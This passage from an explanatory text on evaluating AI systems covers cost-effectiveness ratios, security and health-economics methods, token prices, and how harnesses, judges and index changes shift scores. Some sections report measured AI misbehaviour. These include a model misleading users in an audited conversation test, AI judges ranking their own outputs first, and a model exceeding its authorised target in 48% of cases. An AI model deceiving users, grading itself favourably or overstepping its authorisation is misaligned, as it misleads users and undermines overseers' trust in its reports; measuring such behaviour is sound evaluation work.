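| Cost-utility | A unit that reflects people's preferences | What each extra unit of well-being costs |

Cost-benefit analysis gives the clearest answer, but it requires a price for every effect. Suppose the insurer expects 1,000 attacks a year and loses $1,000 each time one succeeds. A would let 400 through, B 200 and C 50. With these losses added to the price, A costs $600,000 a year, B $500,000 and C $450,000, so C is the cheapest. If each successful attack cost only $400, the totals would be $360,000, $380,000 and $420,000, and A would be the cheapest.

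Cost-effectiveness analysis doesn't require putting a price on an attack, which helps when the board can't agree on one. A composite score most resembles the unit in a cost-utility analysis, because its weights express preferences. But those weights express one insurer's preferences about one set of columns, so nobody else can use the score's points.

### Average and incremental ratios

An average cost-effectiveness ratio divides a system's cost by its effect. An incremental ratio divides the extra cost by the extra effect when a buyer moves from one option to the next:

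incremental ratio = (cost of B − cost of A) / (effect of B − effect of A)

| System | Attacks resisted out of 1,000 | Average cost per attack resisted | Extra cost per extra attack resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | $333 | |
| B | 800 | $375 | $500 (from A) |
| C | 950 | $421 | $667 (from B) |

If a successful attack costs $1,000, the insurer should buy C, even though A has the best average ratio and C the worst. Paying $500 to stop an attack saves money, and so does paying $667 to stop another.

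The average ratio misleads here because it compares each system with spending nothing and resisting no attacks. The insurer doesn't have that option, since without an AI system there would be no such attacks to resist. The incremental ratio compares each system with one that the insurer could buy instead.

### Dividing a composite score by its price

A board that has asked for one figure per system will be tempted to divide each composite score by the price. The table shows the results with equal weights, first for the raw percentages and then for the min-max scores, which are scaled from the worst offer to the best.

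| System | Raw average | Points per $1,000 | Min-max score | Min-max score per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70.0 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| B | 71.7 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| C | 66.7 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.11 |

A is the best value on the raw percentages, and B is the best value on the min-max scores. A value-for-money ratio needs a quality scale on which zero means "worth nothing to the insurer", and neither scale has such a zero. On the min-max scale, zero means the lowest score among the three offers.

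Suppose the insurer already has software that would score 68 on the raw average. A would then improve on it by 2.0 points for $200,000 and B by 3.7 points for $300,000. B now gives more improvement per dollar, and C would score lower than the existing software. B beats A on this measure whenever the existing software scores above 66.7, so the ranking depends on a number that isn't in the table.

The incremental ratio doesn't have this problem, because moving the zero changes both scores equally and leaves the difference between them unchanged. Choosing B over A costs the insurer an extra $100,000 and gains 1.67 points, or $60,000 per point. C costs $100,000 more than B and scores 5 points lower, so economists would say that B dominates C and drop C from the comparison.

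B dominates C only after the weights combine transparency, robustness and security into a single score, so a board that cares a lot about security could discard the system it wants.

The price of a point also depends on the weights. With the board's swing weights on full scales, B leads A by 9.1 points, and each extra point costs about $11,000. Neither figure is useful until someone decides what a point is worth, and points have no meaning outside the table.

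Errors in the test results make the cost per point still less reliable. With equal weights, B's lead of 1.67 points has a standard error of about 2.9. If the true lead were one standard error larger, each point would cost about $22,000. If it were one standard error smaller, B would score below A and cost more, so A would dominate B. When the difference in scores could be zero, analysts do better to report its likely range alongside the extra cost than to divide the cost by the difference.

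### The Cost Benefit Analysis Method

The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed a more careful way of relating several qualities to cost, the Cost Benefit Analysis Method. It helps engineers choose between possible changes to a software system, known in the method as architectural strategies.

The first version, which Asundi, Kazman and Klein (2001), in *Using Economic Considerations to Choose Among Architecture Design Alternatives*, based on Keeney and Raiffa's theory, had people divide 100 votes among qualities such as performance and availability. In practice, people interpreted these words differently. Kazman, Asundi and Klein (2002), in *Making Architecture Design Decisions*, therefore replaced the abstract qualities with scenarios, such as "the share of orders that the system loses". The revised method has these main steps:

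1. The people with a stake in the system collect scenarios and keep the most important third.
2. For each scenario, they state the worst, current, desired and best results.
3. They divide 100 votes among the scenarios, and the votes become weights. They then keep the top half.
4. They give each of the four results a utility from 0 to 100. Joined up, these points form a utility-response curve, which is a value function under another name.
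5. Engineers propose strategies and estimate the result of each one.
6. They read the utility of that result off the curve.
7. They calculate the benefit and divide it by the cost.
8. They fund strategies from the top of the list until the money runs out, after checking that the choice makes sense.

The benefit and return of a strategy are

benefit = sum over scenarios of votes × (expected utility − current utility)

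return = benefit / cost

Kazman and colleagues tried this on a NASA system that processes satellite data about the Earth and fills scientists' orders for the data. The group considered ten scenarios and ten strategies, and agreed on the votes by discussion. The first strategy, storing each order as soon as it arrived, would improve three of the scenarios.

| Scenario | Votes | Now | Expected | Utility now | Expected utility | Benefit |
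|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders that fail on submission | 15 | 5% | 2% | 70 | 90 | 300 |
| Lost orders | 15 | under 1% | 0% | 70 | 100 | 450 |
| Help needed to track failed orders | 10 | 25% | 0% | 80 | 100 | 200 |

The total benefit is 950. The estimated cost is 1,200, in a unit the case doesn't specify, so the return is 0.79, the highest of the ten.

The group then listed what could go wrong with each strategy and recalculated the returns as ranges. The table shows the midpoints for the top five strategies from the first ranking.

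| Strategy | Benefit | Cost | First return | Return with risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store orders on arrival | 950 | 1,200 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| Combine small orders | 275 | 400 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Split large orders | 200 | 400 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Skip items that are unavailable | 100 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Notify users only of real failures | 150 | 300 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Storing orders on arrival fell to fourth place because its cost could rise to 7,153, almost six times the estimate. This would happen if all four of the strategy's cost risks occurred and their effects multiplied, with 10% added for estimating errors. If the risks are independent, the group's probabilities imply only about a 5% chance that all four occur. But the average cost under the same probabilities is about 2.4 times the estimate, so the strategy would still have lost its lead if that average had been used.

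The new leader's first place depends on how the group estimated a value between four points on a utility curve. Combining small orders would slow down some large requests, and the share that met their time limit would fall from 60% to 55%. The group estimated that this would reduce utility by 5 points, from 70 to 65. However, it had also given a utility of 0 to any result below 50%. A straight line from 0 at 50% to 70 at 60% gives 35 at 55%, a loss of 35 points. The strategy's benefit would then be 125 and its return 0.31, which would place it sixth in the first ranking. The published figure fits if the group extended the gentler slope above 60% downwards.

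The votes raise a problem also found in swing weighting. People vote with the desired result in mind, but the benefit calculation multiplies their votes by changes in utility on a scale that starts from the worst result. If someone gives a scenario few votes because the system already does well on it, that good performance lowers the scenario's benefit twice, through the few votes and through the small possible gain in utility.

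Unlike the insurer's division, the method measures benefit relative to the current system, so zero means no improvement and the ratio of benefit to cost is meaningful. Ranking strategies by that ratio is also reasonable for NASA, which could fund several from one budget. The insurer will buy only one system, so it should use incremental ratios even if it adopts the rest of the method.

### The Security Attribute Evaluation Method

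Security benefits are hard to price because they consist of incidents that don't happen. Butler (2002), in *Security attribute evaluation method*, compared possible security designs for a financial and accounting system. The work began with a multi-attribute risk assessment that ranked risks by priority. Security specialists then estimated how much each countermeasure would reduce those risks. Butler compared the resulting designs with the organisation's existing security to see whether a more cost-effective design was possible.

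The assessment has several attributes because one attack can do several kinds of damage. The insurer could apply this to system B, which lets through 200 of the 1,000 expected attacks. Suppose 198 of these misfile a letter and 2 expose medical records. The board scores each kind of damage from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst it can imagine) and gives each kind a weight.

| | Misfiled letter | Exposed records |
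|---|---|---|
| Money lost (weight 0.3) | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Harm to claimants (weight 0.5) | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Staff time (weight 0.2) | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| Damage per attack | 0.017 | 0.84 |
| Attacks per year | 198 | 2 |
| Damage per year | 3.4 | 1.7 |

The insurer should start with software that removes medical details before the AI system reads a letter, even though misfiled letters rank first on the list of risks. If the software prevented three in four exposures for $10,000, it would cost about $7,900 per point of damage avoided. A filter that stopped half of the misfiling attacks for $20,000 would cost about $11,900 per point.

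Zero is meaningful in these ratios because it stands for no damage. But the ratios still depend on the specialists' guesses about how often attacks succeed and how well countermeasures work, and rare events like the two exposures are the hardest to guess. If the true number were one exposure a year, the second option would cost about $15,900 per point and the filter would be the better buy. Butler's stated goal was modest. It was to help people judge whether their security spending was consistent with the risks they expected.

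Other methods take more work. NIST published an approach to security budgets that uses the analytic hierarchy process. *A Comparison of Security Safeguard Selection Methods* reports that a case with about 130 requirements would have needed more than 42,000 paired comparisons. An insurer with a short list of threats would probably learn more from a rough estimate of each threat.

### What health economists have in common

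Health economists can compare a cancer drug with a hip replacement because they can measure the benefits of both in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health. A year in poorer health counts for less, with a weight based on people's preferences. In one common survey method, people imagine living ten years with a condition and say how many years in full health they would find equally good. If the answer is eight, a year with the condition counts as 0.8 QALYs.

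The incremental ratio then has a unit that people in the field understand. If an AI tool for reading X-rays adds $300,000 to a hospital's yearly costs and patients gain 10 QALYs as a result, the ratio is $30,000 per QALY. A health service can compare this with the ratio for a new drug, and with the most it is willing to pay per QALY.

AI makes the calculation harder because a tool that reads X-rays affects health only indirectly. It may change a diagnosis, which may change the treatment, which may improve the patient's health, and each step needs evidence. Elvidge, Hawksworth and colleagues (2024), in *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards for Interventions That Use Artificial Intelligence*, set out what a cost-effectiveness study of an AI tool should report. Their checklist, CHEERS-AI, keeps the 28 items of the general standard, adds guidance on AI to 8 of them and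 has 10 new items. The group chose these additions through three rounds of surveys, with 58 participants in the first and 31 in the last.

Several items would be just as useful to the insurer:

- which version of the system the study evaluated, and whether it changes with use
- whether the system decides or only advises
- how the people in the training data differ from those on whom researchers measured the effect
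- what it costs to buy, install and maintain

Members of the group tried the CHEERS-AI checklist on nine published studies and found five items that none of the studies had reported adequately. The checklist covers reporting, not methods, so it can't fix a bad study, but it makes gaps easier to see.

Godoy Junior, Boverhof and colleagues reviewed 117 economic studies of medical AI in *Technological Maturity and Cost-Effectiveness of Medical Artificial Intelligence*. Most claimed savings or good value, but only 28% included the cost of putting the tool into use and only 57% included the cost of running it. In 63% of the studies, the tool was at level 4 or 5 on a nine-level scale of readiness, so its effect in ordinary hospitals was still largely unknown.

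Leaving out these costs affects the two sides of a comparison unequally. A hospital that compares a new tool with its existing practice has to install only the new tool, so the omission makes AI look cheaper. The insurer could make a similar mistake. If A needed $110,000 a year more staff time than B to connect and supervise, counting that difference would bring A to $310,000 against B's $300,000. B would then have both the better score and the lower cost, so the insurer would no longer have to decide whether a higher score was worth $60,000 per point.

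*Economic Value of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, presented by Teali, Kolasa and colleagues in May 2026, reviews 34 studies. Thirty gave incremental ratios, and 27 of these found the AI tool cost-effective in at least one scenario. In 18, the tool cost less than existing care and worked at least as well. Such results need strong evidence, because 31 of the 34 tools were additions to existing care, and an added tool lowers total cost only if it saves more elsewhere than it costs.

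None of the 34 studies modelled how the tool's performance changes as it learns, and none reported how its training population differed from the patients it was used on. The first omission may matter less, since Elvidge and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet observed a medical AI tool becoming more effective by learning in use. The second is more serious, because a tool trained on one hospital's patients can do worse on another's, and a cost-effectiveness ratio calculated from the first group would then be too favourable.

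### What could play that role for transparency

For transparency, the closest equivalent to a QALY would be an outcome that matters to people and that the other qualities also affect. For the insurer, one candidate is the number of letters that end up in the right place after clerks have checked them.

Of 100 altered letters, A files 70 correctly and B files 85. Suppose A's fuller documents and explanations help clerks catch 20 of its 30 mistakes, while B's help them catch 5 of its 15. Both systems then end with 90 letters in the right place, and A costs $100,000 a year less, minus the cost of the clerks' extra time. Transparency and robustness are now both measured in correctly filed letters, so the insurer no longer has to decide how many checklist items equal one correct letter. These numbers are invented, and the insurer would have to run a trial with clerks to get real ones.

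This measure leaves out part of what people want from transparency. A claimant may want to know why the insurer suspected fraud even when the suspicion was right, and may need to know to challenge it. Researchers could use survey questions like those behind the QALY, asking claimants how many extra days they would wait for a payment to get a clear explanation. If the typical answer was three days, the insurer could compare the value of an explanation with that of a faster system.

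Regulators and auditors want a different measure, perhaps the hours an inspector needs to answer a fixed set of questions about a system. One unit probably can't serve clerks, claimants and inspectors, and averaging across them would again raise the problem of whose weights count.

The QALY is disputed too. Critics object that it gives less value to extending the lives of people with lasting disabilities, because each of their years counts for less than one. A unit based on how well people use an explanation could similarly give no credit for explaining things to people who struggle to read it. Health economists accept the QALY's faults partly because it lets them compare very different treatments. An insurer choosing between three products of the same kind gains less from a universal unit, so it can treat letters, attacks and days as separate effects.

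### Prices that don't stay still

The figures in the cost column also go out of date quickly, because the price of a given level of ability has been falling fast. Suppliers of language models usually charge by the token, a short piece of text. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied the tokens that models used on a benchmark by the lowest prices on offer between April 2024 and November 2025. They then estimated how fast the price of a fixed score fell, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

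| Benchmark | Price of the same score fell each year by a factor of | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32.2 |

A factor below 1 would mean the price rose, so the software result, based on only 13 data points, is compatible with no fall in price. This uncertainty is unfortunate for buyers because software repair is the closest of the three to a long practical task. The cost of running the best-scoring model of the day rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because newer models were larger and produced more text while reasoning. A buyer who always wants the best model can therefore pay more every year even as the price of last year's quality falls.

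*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a slower fall. It estimated each model's ability from many benchmarks and found that the price per token at constant ability fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with an interval of roughly 10% to 59%. Following the same models over time shows a fall of only about 7% a year. Suppliers rarely cut the price of an existing model by much, and most of the gain comes from new models that do more for a similar price. If B's supplier keeps the same model in the product for three years, the insurer may benefit little from falling prices.

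Buyers want to know the cost of a finished task, which also depends on how many tokens a model uses. The evidence on this is poor. An early version of Zhu's study reported a fall in the quality-adjusted price per task, but the current version withdraws that finding because all twelve relevant intervals include zero. Zhu had only one measurement of token use per model, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to earlier months. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance is falling 13-fold a year. Zhu's task data cover only 14 of the 87 models behind that estimate, so they can't confirm or refute it.

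The studies partly answer different questions. Epoch AI tracks the lowest price of reaching a fixed level of performance, which is what a buyer willing to switch products every few months would pay. Zhu tracks the whole range of models on sale. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compares models with people. It estimates that a leading model costs about 3% as much as a human on tasks that it completes half the time, and that this percentage hasn't risen as the tasks have become longer. An insurer would have to add the cost of the failures, including the clerks who find and redo them.

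Zhu's study also shows that dividing money by a composite score can give a very different result even when the ranking hardly changes. He suspected that six of the benchmarks behind his scale of ability had leaked into models' training data, so he recalculated the scale without them. The old and new rankings had a rank correlation of 0.998. But with two of his three ways of handling measurement error, the estimated yearly fall in price became much smaller, because the gaps between models had changed. An incremental ratio depends on those gaps. For example, B ranks above A under both the insurer's equal weights and its swing weights, but an extra point costs $60,000 under one and $11,000 under the other.

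Costs can also vary within a single contract. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found large differences in token use between coding problems, and between repeated attempts at the same problem. Agents repeatedly feed the information they have gathered back into the model, so the input costs more in total than the output. Sorting a letter is simpler than repairing software, but a 40-page claim with medical reports could still cost far more to sort than a change of address. The insurer can measure the spread by running each system on a few hundred of its own letters and recording the cost of each letter. It could also negotiate a fixed price per letter, which moves the risk to the supplier, though the supplier will probably charge for taking it.

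## Why a learned system's scores change with the conditions of testing

Every calculation so far has treated the insurer's scores as fixed properties of A, B and C. But the testers produced each score with particular letters, settings and software, and other choices could have given different scores. This can happen with any program, but it matters much more for learned systems, whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data. A change in conditions can add noise, which averages out when testers repeat the test, or bias, which doesn't. It can also break an assumption that the composite score depends on.

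### A task that nobody can fully specify

A programmer can check a tax calculator against the tax code, but nobody can write rules that decide, for every possible letter, whether it is about storm damage. The supplier therefore trains a model on examples. Many models would fit the same examples equally well, and which one the supplier gets depends partly on chance, such as the random numbers at the start of training.

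D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that models from the same training procedure can do equally well on ordinary test data and then behave very differently in use, a problem they called underspecification. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, point out that developers often make generative AI deliberately open-ended, so it is hard to say what a test should measure. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) notes that a benchmark result applies to one particular distribution of test items.

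Suppose B's supplier trained its model twice and tested both versions on altered letters, 80% with spelling mistakes and 20% with a missing page.

| Version of B | Spelling mistakes | Missing page | Robustness score | Score if half the letters lack a page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 | 65 | 85 | 77.5 |
| Second | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 |

The two versions get the same test score but would perform differently on letters from a faulty scanner. If the insurer had bought the first version, the faulty scanner would lower B's equal-weight average from 71.7 to 69.2, which is below A's 70.0, assuming the scanner didn't affect A. This error is a bias, because a longer test with the same mixture of letters would give 85 again.

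Models with equal composite scores can also differ in use. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and combines the results into an index, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 the same score of 53. One test in the index simulates office work across several business applications. Astra completed every objective without breaking a restriction in 41.6% of these tasks, and Claude Fable 5.1 in 32.1%. A buyer who saw only the index scores would miss this gap. Chance in training isn't its main cause, since the models come from different companies.

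### Wording and chance

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it calculates the probability of every possible next token, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* specifies a temperature of 0, the least random setting, for models that answer directly and 0.6 for models that reason first, unless the developer recommends something else.

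In *ASSERT*, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) used their AI auditing tool of the same name to measure how much such variation matters. Their main example tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 misleads people in conversation. xAI's Grok 4.3 played the user in 120 conversations of six turns each. GPT-5.5 itself graded the transcripts and judged that 82% of them followed the rules.

When the researchers reran the conversations three times from the same scenario descriptions, they got rates from 82% to 87%. They treat that range as noise and don't interpret smaller changes. When GPT-5.5 played the user instead of Grok 4.3 in the same scenarios, the rate rose above 90%. This could mean that GPT-5.5 behaves better with a user who phrases things that way, or that the new user gave it fewer chances to mislead. The rate also depended on the kind of conversation. It was 77% when the user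 started from a false claim and 87% in the best of the four kinds.

Repeating a test removes only some of the noise in its score. Suppose B always files 70 of the 100 altered letters correctly and gets each of the other 30 right half the time. Its expected score is 85, and the score from a single run varies by about 2.7 points, which is √(30 × 0.25). Averaging five runs cuts this to 1.2 points. But another sample of 100 letters might include 25 or 35 of the difficult kind, which adds about 2.3 points of error. Five runs therefore lower the total standard error from 3.6 to 2.6 points, and rerunning the same letters more times cannot bring it below 2.3.

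Repeating a test doesn't remove the effect of its wording. If the testers' instructions happen to suit C better than B, C will have an advantage in every run. The insurer can write the instructions in several ways, run each system on all of them, and report the spread of scores along with the average.

### The software around the model

Testers connect a model to a test with software called a harness. The harness sends the model its tasks, carries out the model's actions and controls how much of its earlier work the model can see. It can affect the score more than anything else in the test.

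ARC Prize, a foundation that publishes tests of general reasoning, has AI models play unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions in its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's results with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The rows show how much reasoning the testers requested.

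| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The technology news site TNW reports in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra with no reasoning effort on the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort on the Standard harness by 34 points. Many people had compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, as TNW admits it did in its own launch coverage. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

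OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why the harness affected GPT-5.6 Sol so much. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. When the history grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. With both settings changed, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra later found an even bigger gap in points.

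OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings that its customers use. ARC Prize prefers a minimal harness that is the same for every company's models, but now reports both results because they measure different things. The insurer is buying a finished product, so it should care more about results from the settings customers use. It would be a mistake to take B's score from one harness and C's from the other, because a difference of 37 points in one of three equally weighted columns moves the composite by more than 12 points, and B leads A by 1.7.

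Changing the harness sometimes makes little difference. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Astra scores 59% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, in one index and 56% in another that runs it inside OpenAI's coding product, Codex. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 40% and 37% in the same two indexes. Both models score 3 points lower in Codex and the gap between them stays at 19 points, so a buyer comparing the two would reach the same conclusion either way.

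### When an update makes a new system

B's supplier may replace the model inside its product during the insurer's contract. The product would keep its name, but the scores would describe the old version. For instance, switching from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra would raise a supplier's score on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents from 55 to 62, but lower its score on DeepSWE, one of the tests in that index, from 72% to 68%. The supplier could honestly advertise the update as an improvement, but customers whose work resembles DeepSWE would probably be worse off.

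Whether a changed system still counts as the same one has legal consequences. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be assessed before they go on the market, monitored afterwards, and assessed again after a "substantial modification". *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a hospital whose AI system sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak changes the mix of patients, the supplier retrains the system every night for about a month and adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation. The hospital's own engineers make further changes. The supplier insists that it is the same system because its accuracy hasn't changed, but many clinicians want a full reassessment.

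Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same if it keeps its function, its list of requirements for working properly, and the overall level at which it meets them. By this test, the hospital's system is probably a new one, because the fairness constraints and explanations changed the list of requirements. The answer would be different if the original documents had provided for these changes.

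The same three parts can show whether two products are the same at one moment. In another of Ferrario's cases, a vendor offers an airport authority two border-control systems, charges much more for the faster one, and justifies the price with an index of "system operational adequacy". The authority thinks the extra speed makes no difference to passengers in a queue. On Ferrario's account, whether the two systems are the same depends on whether speed was among the agreed requirements.

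The third part of the test is the hardest to apply. No two rounds of testing give exactly the same level, so an unchanged system would often fail. Fogliato and colleagues suggest comparing any change after an update with the variation between runs of the same system. Ferrario's overall level also combines many requirements into one figure, so a gain on one can offset a loss on another. If an update raised B's transparency from 50 to 60 and lowered its security from 80 to 70, the equal-weight average would still be 71.7, although 50% more attacks would succeed. The insurer would do better to set a separate tolerance for each quality and to require the supplier to announce updates in time for a retest.

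### Qualities that move together

A trained model stores what it has learned in one set of numbers, its parameters. Training it to resist attacks changes the same parameters it uses to process ordinary inputs. Li, Qi and colleagues (2021) collected early evidence in *Trustworthy AI* that improving one quality can worsen another. Training image classifiers on deliberately misleading inputs made them more robust but could lower their accuracy on normal ones. Making a model fairer could reduce its accuracy and robustness for some groups of people, and protecting privacy could make detailed explanations harder to give. The researchers concluded that developers can't improve each quality separately and expect the improvements to add up.

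The links aren't always trade-offs. Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one. This hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. On a test of office tasks, however, Astra's Elo rating, which is calculated from head-to-head comparisons, was about 45 points lower than its predecessor's. Artificial Analysis noticed that Astra took far fewer steps on these tasks, an average of 24 against 45. This may explain the lower rating, but comparing two finished models can't show which change in training caused which result.

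Suppose the insurer asks B's supplier for better security. The supplier trains the system to reject suspicious letters, which raises security from 80 to 90. But the system now also rejects some honest letters with odd spelling, so robustness falls from 85 to 73 and the average drops from 71.7 to 71.0. If the supplier sends the new security score without updating the robustness score, the insurer will calculate an average of 75.0 by mixing scores from two versions of the system.

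Links like these don't by themselves violate preferential independence, which concerns only what the insurer wants. But the calculation assumes that all the scores describe the same version of the system, so the insurer needs to repeat every test after a change, including those for qualities that nobody meant to change.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

As with repeated attacks, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the failure rate. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a perfect result, analysts look for the p that makes this chance 5%:

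p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible rate (95% confidence) | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | about 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | about 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | about 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00030% | about 3 |

A perfect score is hard to interpret without the number of trials. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards in customers' versions, did so in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in 0%. The improvement is large, but if the test had 100 cases, a score of 0% would be compatible with a true rate of 3%, which could matter a great deal in a product that runs millions of tasks.

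The insurer has the same difficulty with exposed medical records. An earlier estimate for B was 2 exposures in 1,000 attacks. At that rate, a test with 100 attacks would show no exposure 82% of the time, and a test with 1,000 would show none about 14% of the time.

The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use. If one template produced all the letters in a test, 1,000 letters may contain much less information than 1,000 varied letters would. Red teaming is better for finding out that a failure is possible, but it doesn't show how often ordinary users would encounter it.

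Rare failures barely affect a composite score, even when testers have measured them perfectly. Cutting failures from 0.3% to 0.03% would prevent nine in ten of them but add only 0.27 points to a security score and 0.09 points to the equal-weight average. An insurer worried about leaks should set a separate limit for them or estimate their cost.

### AI models as graders

Testers can count correctly filed letters automatically, but someone or something has to read an explanation to judge whether it is adequate. Human readers are slow and expensive, so testers increasingly use another AI model to judge explanations, and its judgments become part of the score.

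Fogliato and colleagues had three models take part in the deception test and judge every transcript. The table shows the percentage of the 120 conversations that each judge rated honest.

| System under test | Judge: GPT-5.5 | Judge: Claude Opus 4.7 | Judge: Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82 | 80 | 95 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64 | 97 | 99 |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 67 | 97 |

All three judges read the same transcripts, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each ranked itself first. Earlier research also found that language models tend to prefer their own writing. Self-preference can't fully explain the scores, since Grok 4.3 gave its highest score to Claude Opus 4.7.

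Judges can also give similar total scores while disagreeing about which cases to mark down. GPT-5.5 gave itself a score of 82, and Claude Opus 4.7 gave it 80. Yet of the 36 conversations that at least one of them marked as dishonest, both marked only 10. Claude Opus 4.7 more often marked down cases where the system gave in slightly to a persistent user, while GPT-5.5 more often marked down plain factual errors.

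The score also depends on the judge's instructions. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to mark a violation on any plausible evidence, the honesty rate was about 80%. When they asked for clear and direct evidence, it rose above 90%. A longer list of criteria can also lower the score, because a conversation in this audit counted as honest only if it passed every criterion that applied. If ten criteria apply and the judge wrongly marks a violation on each one 2% of the time, independently, a perfectly honest system will fail 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, of its conversations. Fogliato and colleagues derive this effect from the scoring rule and don't claim that their judge's errors follow this pattern.

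Changing the judge has much less effect when there is a correct answer to compare with. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the judges for three of its tests, including a set of difficult exam questions, and also updated another test. Most models' overall index scores changed by less than a point, though one rose by 2.7. The index also includes office projects with no single correct answer, which the company grades using panels of three models from different developers. The same judge always grades a given checklist item, so a lenient judge helps every system equally on that item.

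For the insurer, swapping the judge model could bias one column of the table by 15 points, the difference between 80 and 95 in the first row. The insurer should find out which model graded each supplier's system and have claims handlers grade a sample of the same cases.

### When the index changes and the system doesn't

A change in a composite score may come from the scoring, as with the Foundation Model Transparency Index. If testers replaced the insurer's security test with a harder one and B's score fell from 80 to 65, its average would drop from 71.7 to 66.7. The same drop could occur if the test stayed the same and B became easier to attack.

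Claude Opus 5 came first on version 4.1.1 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in August 2026, with a score of 63. A month later it scored 51 on version 4.3, for which the company had replaced several tests with harder ones and changed the weights of the four categories.

| Version | Office work and other agent tasks | Coding | Science | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 (August 2026) | 34% | 24% | 24% | 18% |
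| 4.2 and 4.3 (September 2026) | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| 5.0 (October 2026) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

By version 5.0, Artificial Analysis had removed, replaced or upgraded every test in the August version of its index. The company gave good reasons for starting these changes (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Leading models had little room left to improve on one of the science tests, and the company wanted more realistic tasks and more private questions. It also said that it had held back updates to keep the index stable during major model launches.

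The revisions changed the ranking at the top as well as the level of the scores. On version 4.2, Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead of Astra, and Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by 4 points. On version 4.3, Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 and led GPT-5.6 Sol by 6. Version 4.3 added two tests that together carry 15% of the weight. Astra's leads on these tests, multiplied by their weights, account for more than 2 of the 6 points.

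Analysts who have the separate scores can split a change in the total into two parts. If w is a quality's old weight, w′ its new weight, and v and v′ its old and new values, then

change in total = sum of (w′ − w) × v + sum of w′ × (v′ − v)

The change in a score has two parts, one from the new weights and one from the new results. Suppose the insurer replaces its equal weights with the board's swing weights on full scales, and B's security falls from 80 to 70 in the same year. The new weights add 4.9 points and the weaker security subtracts 4.2. B's published score rises from 71.7 to 72.4, so the board sees a small improvement even though B has become less secure.

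A harder test and a worse system both change v, so the formula can't distinguish them. To find out which one changed it, testers have to run the old system on the new test. Artificial Analysis does something similar by publishing all its scores under the latest version, which makes scores from the same day comparable. A 63 that a buyer wrote down in August still isn't comparable with a score from September.

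### Declaring the measurement first

ASSERT is meant to make results repeatable by having researchers write down what they are measuring before they measure it. They have to settle four things:

- the concept, with a definition of what counts as an example of it
- the unit they will score, such as a whole conversation
- the population of cases that the result should describe
- the quantity they want to estimate, such as the share of conversations that follow the rules

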